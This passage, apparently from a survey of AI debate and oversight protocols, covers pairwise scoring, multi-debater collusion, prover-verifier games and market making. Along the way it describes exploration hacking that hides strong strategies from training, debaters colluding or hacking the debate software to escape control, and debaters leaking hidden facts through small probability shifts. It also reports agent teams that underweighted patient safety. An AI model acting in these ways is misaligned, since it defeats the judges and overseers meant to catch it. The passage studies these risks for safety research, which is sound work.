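The sketch offers only weak evidence for the first claim, that ordinary training can find the equilibrium. Efficient methods exist for simple Stackelberg games whose strategies fit in a table, but a debate between language models is not such a game. A model might also engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, a debater could never use a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Training would then seem to have converged, although better play was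 available. UK AISI lists several ideas for detecting this, such as sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration should find, but says that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.

The second claim depends on a proof that the debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument and counterargument. The July 2026 correction shows how much can depend on such a proof, since the error was in the definition of the condition that arguments must satisfy. Even with a correct theorem, developers need evidence that real arguments are stable, and the sketch includes a place for that evidence but provides none.

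The exhaustive examination could also be wrong. Human judges may share biases that no amount of debate removes. Alice may use a word in different senses in different places, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg". Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate follows only one subclaim at a time and has no check for it. Some truths may also be hard to argue for if a model knows them only as rules of thumb learned from many examples.

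The third claim relies on continuing to train the model by debate during deployment. This keeps rewarding correct answers, but it corrects mistakes only after they happen, so the fourth claim has to establish that a few mistakes are tolerable. The sketch assumes that every error does as much damage as possible, and argues that sabotaging a research project would take many coordinated bad actions. If a model takes 1,000 actions and 1% are bad, the roughly ten bad actions are acceptable only if sabotage needs considerably more. The company resets the data centre after each run so that bad actions can't accumulate, although copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating. The third and fourth claims both fail where a single bad action could cause a catastrophe, and UK AISI has only early ideas for replacing them.

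## A separate pair of agents for each step

In all the protocols so far, the same debaters speak from the first statement to the last. If Alice says something false in her second statement, even by honest mistake, her reward still depends on it when she makes her third. Admitting the mistake would help the judge but might make her lose the debate, so she can learn during training to defend it.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested using a new pair of debaters at every step. Alice 1 and Bob 1 make the opening statements, Alice 2 and Bob 2 make the next statements, and so on. The judge sees the whole exchange and decides which debater won in each pair. Each pair plays a zero-sum game, but Alice 3 gains nothing when the judge sides with Alice 2, so she has no reason to defend what Alice 2 said.

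A single neural network could play all the debaters, as long as training rewards each statement based only on the verdict for its own pair.

### A four-step example

Suppose the traveller wants to go away in March and has $2,000. At each step Alice speaks first and Bob answers.

1. Alice recommends Alaska for its glaciers. Bob recommends Bali for its beaches.
2. Alice says that a ferry runs to the glacier in March. She has misread the timetable, and Bob says that the ferry starts in May.
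3. Alice can admit the mistake and add that a bus goes to the glacier all year. Or she can invent a special March sailing.
4. Alice says that Bali would cost $2,700. Bob says that Bali is warmer.

The judge believes the invented sailing 60% of the time. Alice then wins steps 2 and 3, and otherwise she loses both. Her chances of winning each step are:

| Step | If Alice admits the mistake | If Alice invents a sailing |
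|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.625 |

In a two-player debate, the same Alice makes all four statements and gets one reward. If that reward is the average of her scores in the four steps, she should invent the sailing, because doing so scores only slightly worse than telling the truth in step 3 and may improve her score in step 2.

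With pairwise scoring, Alice 3 gets 0.7 for admitting the mistake and 0.6 for inventing the sailing, so she admits it. Alice 2 gets nothing, which teaches her to read timetables more carefully.

The separation has to be fairly strict. If Alice 3 also received a share w of Alice 2's reward, inventing the sailing would earn her 0.6 + 0.6w, and she would again gain by lying if w were above one sixth.

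Pairwise scoring doesn't discourage a lie that helps a debater win her own step. If the judge believed the invented sailing more than 70% of the time, Alice 3 would use it even if she didn't care about Alice 2 at all. Alice 3 also needs a judge who gives credit for corrections. Under the ordinary rules, a debater who abandons her line of argument loses, so the judge would need new instructions to ask which statement was more useful instead of which destination is winning.

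### Judging the middle of a debate

Irving and colleagues' main objection to their own idea is that it may make the judge's task much harder. An amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but may not know which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. Experts can misjudge single moves too. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant.

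A statement in a debate can seem pointless until a later one builds on it. Suppose Alice 2 mentions that the traveller's passport expires in April, and Alice 4 later adds that Indonesia turns away visitors whose passports have less than six months left. The judge has to notice that the point in step 4 depended on step 2 and divide the credit between the two agents. This isn't necessary in a two-player debate, where the same agent makes both points.

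The judge also has to give four verdicts instead of one, and there is some evidence that having an AI judge compare solutions or check smaller pieces doesn't make it harder to fool. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding only the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than one that scored solutions one at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. They also tried making the model write its solution as short numbered steps, so the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than without the steps and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics. Neither test included an opponent, so they are weak evidence about how well a judge would do with Bob's help.

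### Games with more than two players

Irving and colleagues also note that games with more than two players are harder to solve. For a two-player zero-sum game whose strategies fit in a table, finding an equilibrium is in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. With more players, it is in PPAD, a larger class of problems that always have a solution, but for which no known fast method always finds one. Training results in 2018 were consistent with this. Methods for training several agents existed, but the most impressive results came from two-player games such as Go.

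The theoretical objection concerns games in general, and it is weaker for this one because each pair speaks once, after reading everything before it. For every possible debate up to its turn, the last pair faces a two-player zero-sum game, so in principle one can work out its best play. With those answers fixed, the pair before it also faces a two-player zero-sum game, and so on back to the first pair. The number of possible debates is astronomical, but that is equally true with two debaters.

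This argument leaves another problem unsolved. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same average reward in every equilibrium. In the pairwise game, however, Bob 4 may have two closing statements that are equally good for him, only one of which exposes a mistake by Alice 2. Her reward then depends on which one he uses.

Irving and colleagues defend the pairwise game by observing that it can imitate any two-player debate. It does so when the judge gives a single verdict and every Alice receives the same score. In the example, each of the four Alices would score 0.625 on average if Alice 3 invented the sailing, so she would invent it, just as a single Alice would.

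Irving and colleagues know of no natural way to do the reverse. Giving one Alice the sum of the four scores doesn't work, because she would give up 0.1 in step 3 to gain 0.6 in step 2. The pairwise game is therefore at least as general as the two-player one, and they think it might be stronger if people can solve the problems of judging and training.

### What present training rewards

Current debate training still gives Alice an incentive to defend a wrong answer. In the ABA protocol, where Alice replies to Bob's critique, Kenton and colleagues give her reply the same reward as her solution. She can't change the solution by the time she writes the reply, so if its answer is wrong, she can earn a reward only by getting the judge to accept it. Her instructions also tell her to "try your hardest to argue against Bob's critique".

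A pairwise version would need a second verdict, on whether the reply was accurate and useful. Alice could then do well by conceding a real error, although her solution would still lose.

It is unclear how much harm the present incentive does. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiments selected the replies that most raised the judge's score, and so in effect searched for the most convincing defence of a fixed solution. This made essentially no difference to the accuracy of the solutions selected, compared with using ordinary replies. But best-of-n can't reveal tricks that an untrained model would rarely try.

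### Rewards for single turns

Nobody seems to have tested the 2018 proposal, which uses a new pair of agents at each step of one debate and has a judge score every pair. But researchers have begun to reward language models turn by turn in other settings. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) distinguishes methods that apply one number to every turn of an interaction from methods that calculate a separate number for each turn. Ordinary debate training is closer to the first kind, because one verdict on the whole debate determines every reward.

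The nearest thing to pairwise scoring is a system that Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, built to let models improve through discussion. In each round, one agent proposes a solution, another turn goes to a critic, and a third to a scorer, who gives the solution 1, 2 or 3 points. The system draws the agent for each turn at random. For a score of τ, the rewards are

solution: (τ − 1)/2  critique: (3 − τ)/2

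so a score of 2 gives each side 0.5. With four agents, the next solution comes from a different agent three times out of four. Even if the same agent gets the turn, its reward covers only the new solution, so it gains nothing by standing up for the old one.

Xue and colleagues trained four copies of a small Qwen model this way. When the trained models answered questions alone, their scores rose by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on seven tests of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. The opposition within each pair was important. In a version without the scorer, where critics' approval set the solution's reward and critics were rewarded for agreeing with one another, the agents learned to approve everything and ended up worse than untrained models.

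The scorer in this system sees only the question, one solution and one critique. Each pair is a small debate that makes sense by itself, so the scorer avoids the difficulty of judging the middle of a longer one. The design also gives up arguments that build across several steps, which are the reason for having a long debate. Xue and colleagues did not compare their rewards with a single reward for the whole discussion, or check whether agents became more willing to drop earlier errors, so the gains can't be attributed to pairwise scoring.

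Other projects have only some of the ingredients:

- Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, use separate parameters for each agent at each turn. But the reward for a turn also counts the quality of everyone's later answers, and the agents are working together. Separate models therefore don't guarantee separate incentives.
- *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) asks an AI judge for exactly one score per turn. There is only one agent, which searches for information, and the judge's prompt includes the correct answer.
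- *PROVE* (2026) trains agents that check each other's work. It compares each verdict only with the same verdict in other runs, so a correct rejection earns credit even if the rest of the run went badly. The reward for a message is the average of both agents' rewards, so the agents aren't opponents.

### Caring only about the current step

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a closely related idea outside debate. Their method, MONA, has an overseer score each step by how useful it seems likely to be, and trains the agent on that score alone. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so simple that poor programs passed. With MONA, it passed fewer of its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it had not seen. Both methods scored each step the same way, but only ordinary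 training let the reward for the program influence how the model wrote the tests.

In that experiment an early step helped a later one, whereas Alice invented the sailing to support an earlier statement. Training each step only on its own score removes both incentives, but it can still reward a trick that fits into a single step, such as telling people what they want to hear, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight. Using a pair of debaters at each step would be one way to do this, since Bob 3 could challenge whatever Alice 3 says.

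Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues suggests that it matters when the judge gives the scores. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan, in an artificial data set where nationality predicted the right decision. MONA worked when an AI overseer scored the rewritten text directly. When the score instead depended on whether a frozen model made the right decision from the text, the model in training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the general risk that the method comes closer to ordinary reinforcement learning the more a step's score depends on what happens afterwards.

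In the 2018 proposal, the judge scores every pair after seeing the whole debate. Alice 2's reward therefore depends on what later debaters say, and she might learn to make statements that lead Bob 3 into an error that makes her look right. Scoring each pair as soon as it has spoken would prevent this. But if Bob 2 had missed the mistake about the ferry and Bob 3 had caught it, the judge would already have rewarded Alice 2 for claiming that a nonexistent sailing was real.

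## More than two debaters, and the risk that they cooperate

Using a new pair of debaters at each step adds agents over the course of a debate, but only two debate each other at a time. Developers could instead add a third debater, Carol, to the debate between Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob might both wrongly believe that the ferry to the glacier runs in March, or each might defend a different false answer. Bob might also notice Alice's mistake but keep quiet because the two are cooperating. In each case, Carol could tell the judge the truth when the other two don't, but the judge would still have to recognise that she is right and they are wrong.

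### One honest server is enough

Computer scientists have solved a version of this problem for ordinary programs. Suppose a company with a weak computer pays several cloud servers to run the same long program, and their results differ. In *Practical Delegation of Computation Using Multiple Servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described a method they call refereed delegation of computation. The company acts as a referee and gets the right result as long as one server is honest, even if the company doesn't know which one. Taking the majority result is less reliable because it fails if most of the servers are dishonest.

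For example, take a program that starts with the number 5 and repeats one step eight times: multiply by 3, add 1, and keep the last two digits. The right result is 85. Carol runs the program and reports 85. Alice and Bob have agreed to report 75, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer. The referee first compares Alice with Carol, asking both for the number they had at earlier points:

| Point in the program | Alice | Carol | Where the dispute must lie |
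|---|---|---|---|
| After step 8 | 75 | 85 | Steps 1–8 |
| After step 4 | 45 | 45 | Steps 5–8 |
| After step 6 | 19 | 9 | Steps 5–6 |
| After step 5 | 36 | 36 | Step 6 |

The referee now does step 6 itself. Three times 36 plus 1 is 109, which leaves 9, so the referee rejects Alice's result. Alice would have lost even if she had given other answers along the way. The referee always keeps a stretch of the program where the two servers agree at the start and disagree at the end, and narrows it to a single step. Carol did that step correctly, so Alice's different result must be wrong.

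The referee then compares Bob with Carol in the same way, since Bob may have put his error at a different step. Every dispute that involves Carol removes a liar, so the referee needs fewer disputes than there are servers. A dispute over a program with a million steps takes about 20 questions. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method for debates about long simulations.

A real program may use far too much memory for a server to send all of it for every question. Each server instead sends a short fingerprint of its memory, which would almost certainly change if the memory did. Once the referee has found the disputed step, the servers reveal only the few pieces of memory that step uses, with evidence that these pieces match the fingerprints.

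The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- Each step of the program has exactly one correct result.
- At least one server runs the program correctly and answers all the referee's questions.
- The referee can carry out any single step.
- Nobody can find two different memories with the same fingerprint.

The dishonest servers can cooperate as closely as they like.

In *Making Games Short* (1997), Feige and Kilian had already studied a referee who exchanges private messages with two competing provers that have unlimited computing power. The referee can decide any problem in PSPACE by asking each prover one question and getting one reply from each, whereas a public debate may need many turns. With more rounds, the referee can decide any problem solvable in exponential time. Private questions help because neither prover can fit its reply to what the other was asked. The result requires the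 provers to be real opponents.

### Copies that fail together

An honest server only has to run a program it was given, but an honest AI debater has to know the answer or at least recognise a false one. Copies of one model tend to know and miss the same things, and training them on the same judge also gives them the same reasons to lie.

Suppose each debater answers 10% of questions incorrectly. The next table compares a majority vote among three debaters with an ideal referee who finds the right answer whenever at least one of them has it. In the middle column, all three debaters are wrong together on 5% of questions, and their errors on the rest are independent.

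| Method | Independent failures | Shared failures on 5% of questions | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debater | 10% wrong | 10% wrong | 10% wrong |
| Majority of three | 2.8% wrong | 5.8% wrong | 10% wrong |
| Ideal referee, three debaters | 0.1% wrong | 5.0% wrong | 10% wrong |

In the middle column, even a hundred debaters would leave 5% of the answers wrong. Only a debater with different weaknesses would help.

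For variety, Carol could come from a different stage of the training run that produced Alice and Bob. Irving and colleagues mention keeping a pool of opponents from different stages so that debaters don't forget how to expose lies. But Carol would then have learned from much the same data as Alice and Bob. A model from another developer would probably differ more, but it might also be weaker, and then Alice could tell lies that Carol can't refute.

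The other assumptions are no easier to meet. A question such as where to go on vacation has no list of steps that everyone accepts. Alice can split her argument into subclaims, but Carol then has to know which one is false, and if the argument is obfuscated, she can't identify it any more than Bob can. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because Carol can check any step by running the program. Doubly-efficient debate offers the same advantage with only two debaters.

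People also make mistakes when they judge the final step, and adding debaters can make it more likely that these mistakes eliminate an honest one. Suppose the judge decides each dispute correctly 90% of the time, and a debater who loses one dispute is out. If Carol is the only honest debater among three, she survives both of her disputes 81% of the time. If she is the only honest one among ten, she may have to win nine disputes, which happens only 39% of the time. Asking several people to judge each dispute would help if their errors were independent, but not if they all shared a misconception.

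### Why debaters shouldn't share a reward

Training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, so Irving and colleagues considered an alternative that rewards both debaters when both are honest. They rejected it because developers have no independent definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the debaters could collude by telling consistent lies.

The ferry example shows how the incentive changes. Alice has said that the ferry runs in March, and Bob knows this is false. Suppose the judge believes anything that goes unchallenged:

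| Reward | Bob exposes the lie | Bob keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Alice 0, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 0 |
| Shared, if both seem honest | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 1, Bob 1 |

With a shared reward, exposing Alice costs Bob his own point.

Debaters who meet repeatedly might still try to make a deal. Alice and Bob could take turns losing on purpose, so that each wins half of their debates. But each would also win half if both argued as well as they could. If Bob breaks the deal by winning a debate he was supposed to lose, Alice can't punish him, because her best play afterwards still leaves him with half. Irving and colleagues conclude that remembering past debates doesn't change optimal play in a zero-sum game. In games where both players can gain, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the fear of losing future cooperation can make players keep a deal.

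This argument fails if the debaters want something besides the reward. Suppose each false verdict is also worth 0.01 points to both of them, apart from the reward. If Bob breaks the deal, he gains 1 point once but loses 0.01 in every later debate, so he does better to keep it if more than 100 debates remain. Training that rewards each debate separately doesn't teach a model to plan this way, though the model could have picked up longer-term goals elsewhere.

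A third debater weakens the protection even if the debaters have no outside goals. Suppose the judge divides one point among Alice, Bob and Carol, and each gets a third when all of them argue honestly. Alice and Bob then agree to support the same false claim. The judge is impressed that two debaters agree, and gives them half a point each and Carol nothing. The total hasn't changed, but Alice and Bob have both gained. Two players in a zero-sum game can't do this, because each can gain only at the other's expense.

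The referee in the cloud example avoids the problem by never counting how many servers support a result. Developers could copy this by running separate debates between Alice and Carol and between Bob and Carol, with a new judge for each. Bob's support would then not help Alice against Carol. This would require more judging, and neither judge would hear evidence from the other debate.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that debate rewards models for persuading the judge, which may not serve the truth. They propose a collaborative approach instead. The 2018 objection applies to any collaborative approach that trains models on a shared reward.

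### Goals outside the game

The worst form of collusion would come from debaters who understand that they are in training and want to escape human control. No reward in the game would matter more to them than escaping, so they could cooperate to mislead the judge even though only one debater wins each debate. An AI judge might collude with them. Critics of debate think this becomes more likely the further the models surpass the people who designed the game.

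Collusion between debaters resembles exploration hacking, because a debater who hides an opponent's mistake is deliberately passing up reward. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore relies on the same remedy for both, a search for strategies that would have earned more. Suppose Bob says nothing about the ferry and has a 10% chance of winning. Developers sample 1,000 other replies and find that quoting the timetable would have given him a 90% chance. Whether Bob missed this easy point or held it back, training can now reward the better reply. If a thorough search finds nothing better, that is some evidence that Bob isn't hiding a flaw he knows about.

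However, the search has to be able to find what Bob is hiding. If the 1,000 replies come from Bob's own model and the model avoids the timetable every time, the developers learn nothing. UK AISI's researchers have given less attention to collusion between the debaters and the judge. They think the same approach could apply there, and that a judge much less capable than the debaters might be unable to hold back strategically.

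Debaters could also change the game itself. Irving and colleagues consider a debater, Alice, who hacks the software that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. Her opponent, Bob, could win by reporting the attempt, but only before it succeeds, since afterwards he has nothing to gain. Irving and colleagues would like two protections: debaters who stay honest throughout training, and a game that corrects any who don't. If only the first holds, a single large deviation could break the system.

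Cooperation doesn't require an explicit agreement, which makes it harder to detect. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes treating a group as one agent when this successfully predicts what the group does. One of its examples is a common training design in which an actor chooses actions that a critic will score highly, while the critic learns to predict the true reward. Neither part aims to maximise the true reward, but the system as a whole behaves as if it does.

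The same idea suggests a test for collusion. If Alice and Bob are real opponents, assuming that each wants to win should predict their statements well. If assuming that both want the judge to say yes predicts their statements better, they are probably colluding, even if no message between them is ever found. The test would need debates where the two assumptions lead to different predictions, such as ones where Bob has an easy winning reply.

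### Honest debaters with another aim

A debater may also pursue another aim without lying, losing or getting any help from its opponent. Suppose Alaska is the best destination, and Alice can win by truthfully citing either the scenery or a cheap fare on a particular airline. If she always chooses the airline, she advertises it to every traveller, and Bob can't win by objecting because her statement is true and relevant.

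Holland and colleagues separate a debater's task objective, here winning, from a latent objective, which is anything else it wants to achieve through the debate. They model the debater as choosing a strategy that maximises

Φ + λΨ, subject to Φ ≥ γ,

where Φ is its chance of winning, Ψ measures its success at the other aim, λ is how much it cares about that aim, and γ is the lowest chance of winning that still counts as doing the task. Whenever several strategies win about equally often, the debater can pick the one with the highest Ψ.

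In their main example, Alice nudges her probability estimates up if a hidden fact is true and down if it is false, always within the judge's tolerance, and Ψ is the amount of information the transcript gives away about that fact. Suppose the fact is equally likely to be true or false, every step is an even chance between yes and no, and Alice shifts each probability by 1/1200, half of what the judge tolerates in the simplest case. Someone who sees only the yes and no answers, and guesses the hidden fact from which is more common, would be right this often:

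| Number of steps | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% |

The information per step grows with the square of the shift, so halving the tolerance would cut that information to about a quarter. But the judge would then have to estimate probabilities more precisely, which takes about four times as many human answers.

This channel matters only in very long debates. The work is also theoretical, so it shows what a debater could do but not what trained models do. In an ordinary debate with a few statements, a debater would probably convey much more by choosing which true things to mention. A third debater wouldn't prevent either kind of disclosure. Like Bob, Carol can't win a challenge to an estimate that is within the tolerance.

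### Round-table debate and voting

Researchers also use the term "multi-agent debate" for cooperative discussions, where the final answer is usually the one most of the models support after a few rounds of revision. The models have no judge to convince, and none of them gains when another is wrong. The aim is to get better answers from existing models, not to produce a reward that people can trust.

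When several agents debate, the discussion itself seems to add little. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li tested seven sets of language tasks and found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement researchers usually credit to debate. They also proved that, in a simple model of how agents influence each other, discussion doesn't change an agent's average chance of being right.

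If five models each have an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If they discuss the question before voting, the majority tends to persuade the others, whether it is right or wrong. The models then agree more often, but in Choi and colleagues' theoretical model each is still right 60% of the time on average. Discussion helps only if something makes true answers more persuasive than false ones. Choi and colleagues got better results when they changed the procedure to favor corrections over mistakes.

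Variety seems to help here too. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested five round-table methods on nine benchmarks and found that, even with much more computation, they often did no better than single-model methods such as sampling several answers and taking the most common. Mixing different models in a discussion consistently improved the results.

These findings undermine the idea that exchanging arguments is useful in itself. They don't count directly against the debate game, where the judge and the debaters' opposed rewards are supposed to give true arguments an advantage. Voting works only if the models are right more often than not, while a judge could in principle side with one honest debater against several dishonest ones.

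Mutual criticism doesn't reliably make groups of AI agents safer either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. On the test data, meeting the 95% target would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

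Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. More capable models don't always have larger gaps, though. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

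Srinivasan and colleagues then had separate reviewers, fellow programmers, or the manager review each programmer's work. They tested each arrangement with and without instructions to look for safety problems, and none reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it.

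Much of the problem on the sepsis task was that each agent left safety to the others. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. An AI model had labelled these behaviours from the transcripts. This explanation was weaker for the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

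These teams shared a goal, and reviewers received no reward for finding a flaw, so the experiment is weak evidence about critics trained to win. It does suggest a risk in adding critics, because if Bob and Carol share the reward whenever either one exposes Alice, each can leave the search to the other. Developers could avoid this by rewarding each critic only for the flaws it finds.

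## Agents that deceive on purpose, predict the judge or mediate

Researchers have also designed agents besides extra debaters. Some write deliberately flawed solutions, some predict what the judge will end up believing, and some guide two models to the exact point on which they disagree.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic in 2026 but kept the judge frozen, so any trick that fooled the judge kept working. A prover-verifier game trains the judge too. One model, the prover, writes a complete solution, and a much weaker model, the verifier, estimates whether the solution is right.

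Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such a game in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* to make solutions legible, meaning clear enough that a reader would spot any error. They had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to follow. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible even though its answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

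In the game, one model plays two provers with different prompts. The helpful prover has to write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. The sneaky prover has to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Both provers learn to convince the new verifier.

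The sneaky prover's successful tricks then join the verifier's training data, so they stop working in the next round.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions an average score of 1:

| Solution | Score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
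| Right | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

An unconvincing solution earns −1 whether it is right or wrong, so both provers have to convince the verifier first. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell from the style which prover wrote a solution instead of finding the error.

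The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over time. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and arrived at 75.

The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked it with new provers trained only to deceive. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

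To test whether people benefited too, the researchers collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people, who again had 45 seconds per solution. People judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the untrained model's and correct much more often. A smaller pilot suggested that people also found the sneaky prover's later errors harder to spot, but its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

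The results depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover's solutions became rambling. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

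The main limitation is that both provers' rewards depend on the true answer. Developers can therefore use this game only on problems they can already check, and have to hope that clear writing carries over to other problems. Elasky and colleagues describe the method as improving the legibility of reasoning, not the truth of conclusions. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct answers, but an answer key determines which answers are correct. The verifier also reads one solution at a time, with no opponent to point out any flaws.

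### Separating the solution from its explanation

The helpful prover, trained to write legible solutions, solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only on correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided the legibility tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. They trained a solver only to get answers right, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, but it loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing. A sneaky translator sees the true answer and writes persuasive arguments for false answers.

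On grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that their version of that game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof. They did not test the translations on people. The experiment therefore shows that solutions can be translated with almost no loss of accuracy, but not that the translations are easier for people to check.

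### Breaking a private code

Merlin-Arthur classifiers, which Wäldchen and colleagues developed for image recognition, also combine a helpful agent with a deceptive one. Merlin shows the classifier, Arthur, a small part of a picture to help him identify what the picture contains. Morgana shows him a part chosen to mislead him. Arthur may decline to answer and learns to do so when the evidence is poor.

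Morgana protects against a form of collusion in which Merlin, the helpful agent, and Arthur, the judge, develop a private code. Suppose every picture of a ferry or a bus includes some sky and some ground. Without Morgana, Merlin could show sky for each ferry and ground for each bus, and Arthur would name every picture correctly from evidence unrelated to ferries or buses. Morgana breaks the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a bus.

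### Letting the verifier ask questions

Arthur and the verifier in OpenAI's experiment decide after reading a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study games in which a verifier learns to question one or more provers over many rounds. They compare what each kind of game can decide in principle:

| Game | Provers | Exchange | Problems the verifier can decide |
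|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | 1 | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | One message | MA |
| Debate | 2 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2 | Many rounds, in separate channels | NEXP |

They also prove that, for some problems, reaching an equilibrium in the original game, where a lone prover always argues for "yes", is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable test.

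The version with two provers works like questioning suspects in separate rooms. Suppose Alice claims that a program is correct. The verifier asks her what value a variable has at step 40, then asks Bob an overlapping question without letting him see hers. If the program is faulty, Alice and Bob have to invent a consistent false record without knowing which parts the other has described. In the classical theory, both provers may want the verifier to say yes and may agree on a plan beforehand. Two copies of one model could therefore serve as the provers, provided that neither learns the other's questions. Cross-examination of saved copies reaches NEXP for a similar reason.

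These classes describe ideal players. A trained verifier also needs labelled examples to learn what to ask. It may do well on average but still fail on a faulty program that a prover picks to exploit it. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore consider training it to reduce its worst-case error as well as its average error. They tested their games on a toy graph problem and on a code-checking task with language models.

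More questions don't always help a human verifier. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) assumes that people sometimes carry out checks incorrectly. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and the person mistakenly fails a true claim in 2% of checks. After seven checks, only 0.8% of false claims have survived, but the person has also rejected 13% of true ones.

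### Predicting what the judge will believe

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the second debater with a market maker, a model that receives a yes-or-no question and the arguments so far and predicts the probability that the judge will finally assign to "yes". The other model, the trader, receives the same material and writes an argument. Its reward is how far the argument moves the market maker's prediction, in either direction. When the predictions stop changing, the judge reads everything and gives a probability. The market maker is penalized for each prediction that differed from the judge's probability.

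Suppose the question is whether Alaska would be a better choice than Bali in March, and the judge's final probability that it would is 0.90. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the market maker's loss for predicting p is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.90.

| What the trader adds | Prediction | Trader's reward | Market maker's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |
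| The ferry to the glacier doesn't run in March | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.28 |
| A bus runs all year, and Bali is over budget | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Nothing that matters | 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 |

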